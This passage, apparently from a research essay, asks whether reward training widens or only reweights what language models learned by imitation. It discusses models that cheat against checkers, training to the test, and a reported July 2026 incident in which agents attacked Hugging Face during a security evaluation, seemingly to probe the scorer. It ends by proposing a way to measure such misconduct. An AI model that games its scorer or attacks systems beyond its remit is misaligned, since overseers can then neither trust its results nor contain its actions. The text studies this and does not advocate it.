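If training only reweights the base model's behaviours, it adds no new ones, which should reassure someone who thinks imitation is safe because of its restricted repertoire. But reweighting is still optimisation pressure, which is the source of danger under the other explanation. The improvement in graph colouring from 12% to 96% took three bits of selection. If the base model cheats in 12% of its attempts at some task, and the checker rewards cheating, the same three bits could make it cheat almost every time.

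If training adds abilities, the repertoire explanation loses its main premise, because records of human behaviour provide little evidence about actions people never took. The density ratio then provides little assurance of safety either, because it may be very large for both a brilliant proof and a new kind of fraud.

Reward training can also narrow the repertoire while increasing optimisation pressure, as it did for most of these maths models. A narrower repertoire is no safer if the remaining outputs are the ones the scorer overrates. The pass@k results can't test this directly, because they count correct answers, not harmful ones.

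### Agents that began as imitators

Answering a maths problem is a poor model of what agents do, since an agent can search, read what it finds and change its plan. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of steps an agent could take with its tools. Reward training extended what their agent could do, and the trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen the lead disappear. If this holds for commercial agents, the argument that a trained agent stays within the human repertoire is weakest in settings where the agent can do the most.

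We also cannot assume that a KL penalty keeps a trained agent near its base model. Yue and colleagues, following two earlier methods, left the penalty out of their training runs, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero, although Cohen and colleagues described such penalties in 2025 as universal among leading language models. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower, so the penalty did not preserve the base model's range of solutions.

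ProRL penalises divergence from a reference model but periodically replaces that reference with a newer one. If each stage let an output become 20 times as likely as under the latest reference, five stages could make it 3.2 million times as likely as under the original imitator.

Even the maths experiments show a mild form of training to the test. The checkers look for a final answer in a box, so reward training teaches a model to present answers that way as well as to find them. When Chen and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in any box, the base model's results improved on every benchmark. They attribute part of the gain from short training to following instructions rather than to better reasoning. People also put answers in boxes, and reward training only made the model do it more often.

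In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. One would expect agents strongly selected for scores to take an interest in the scorer, so the incident fits the pressure explanation better than the idea that an agent is safe because it began as an imitator of people. It does not refute the repertoire explanation, because the agents were no longer plain imitators and may have gained abilities that no person had demonstrated.

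Other differences confound the comparison. Such agents have tools and working speeds that no imitated person had, and security evaluations require behaviour that would be alarming anywhere else. Records of human behaviour also include plenty of cheating and hacking, so an agent may have learned them by imitation before reward training made them more common. Even an agent's interest in its scorer could come from imitation, since people also study how they will be assessed, as students do with past exam papers.

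Developers could separate some of these causes by applying the pass@k method to misconduct. They would give the base model and the trained agent the same tools and task, and count how often each one attacks the scorer. If the base model attacks it once in 10,000 attempts and the trained agent in half of them, training has applied about 12 bits of selection to something the imitator already did. If the base model never attacks it in a million attempts, training has probably extended the repertoire. A third agent, trained equally hard on a score that cheating cannot raise, would show whether the flawed score or the training itself was responsible.
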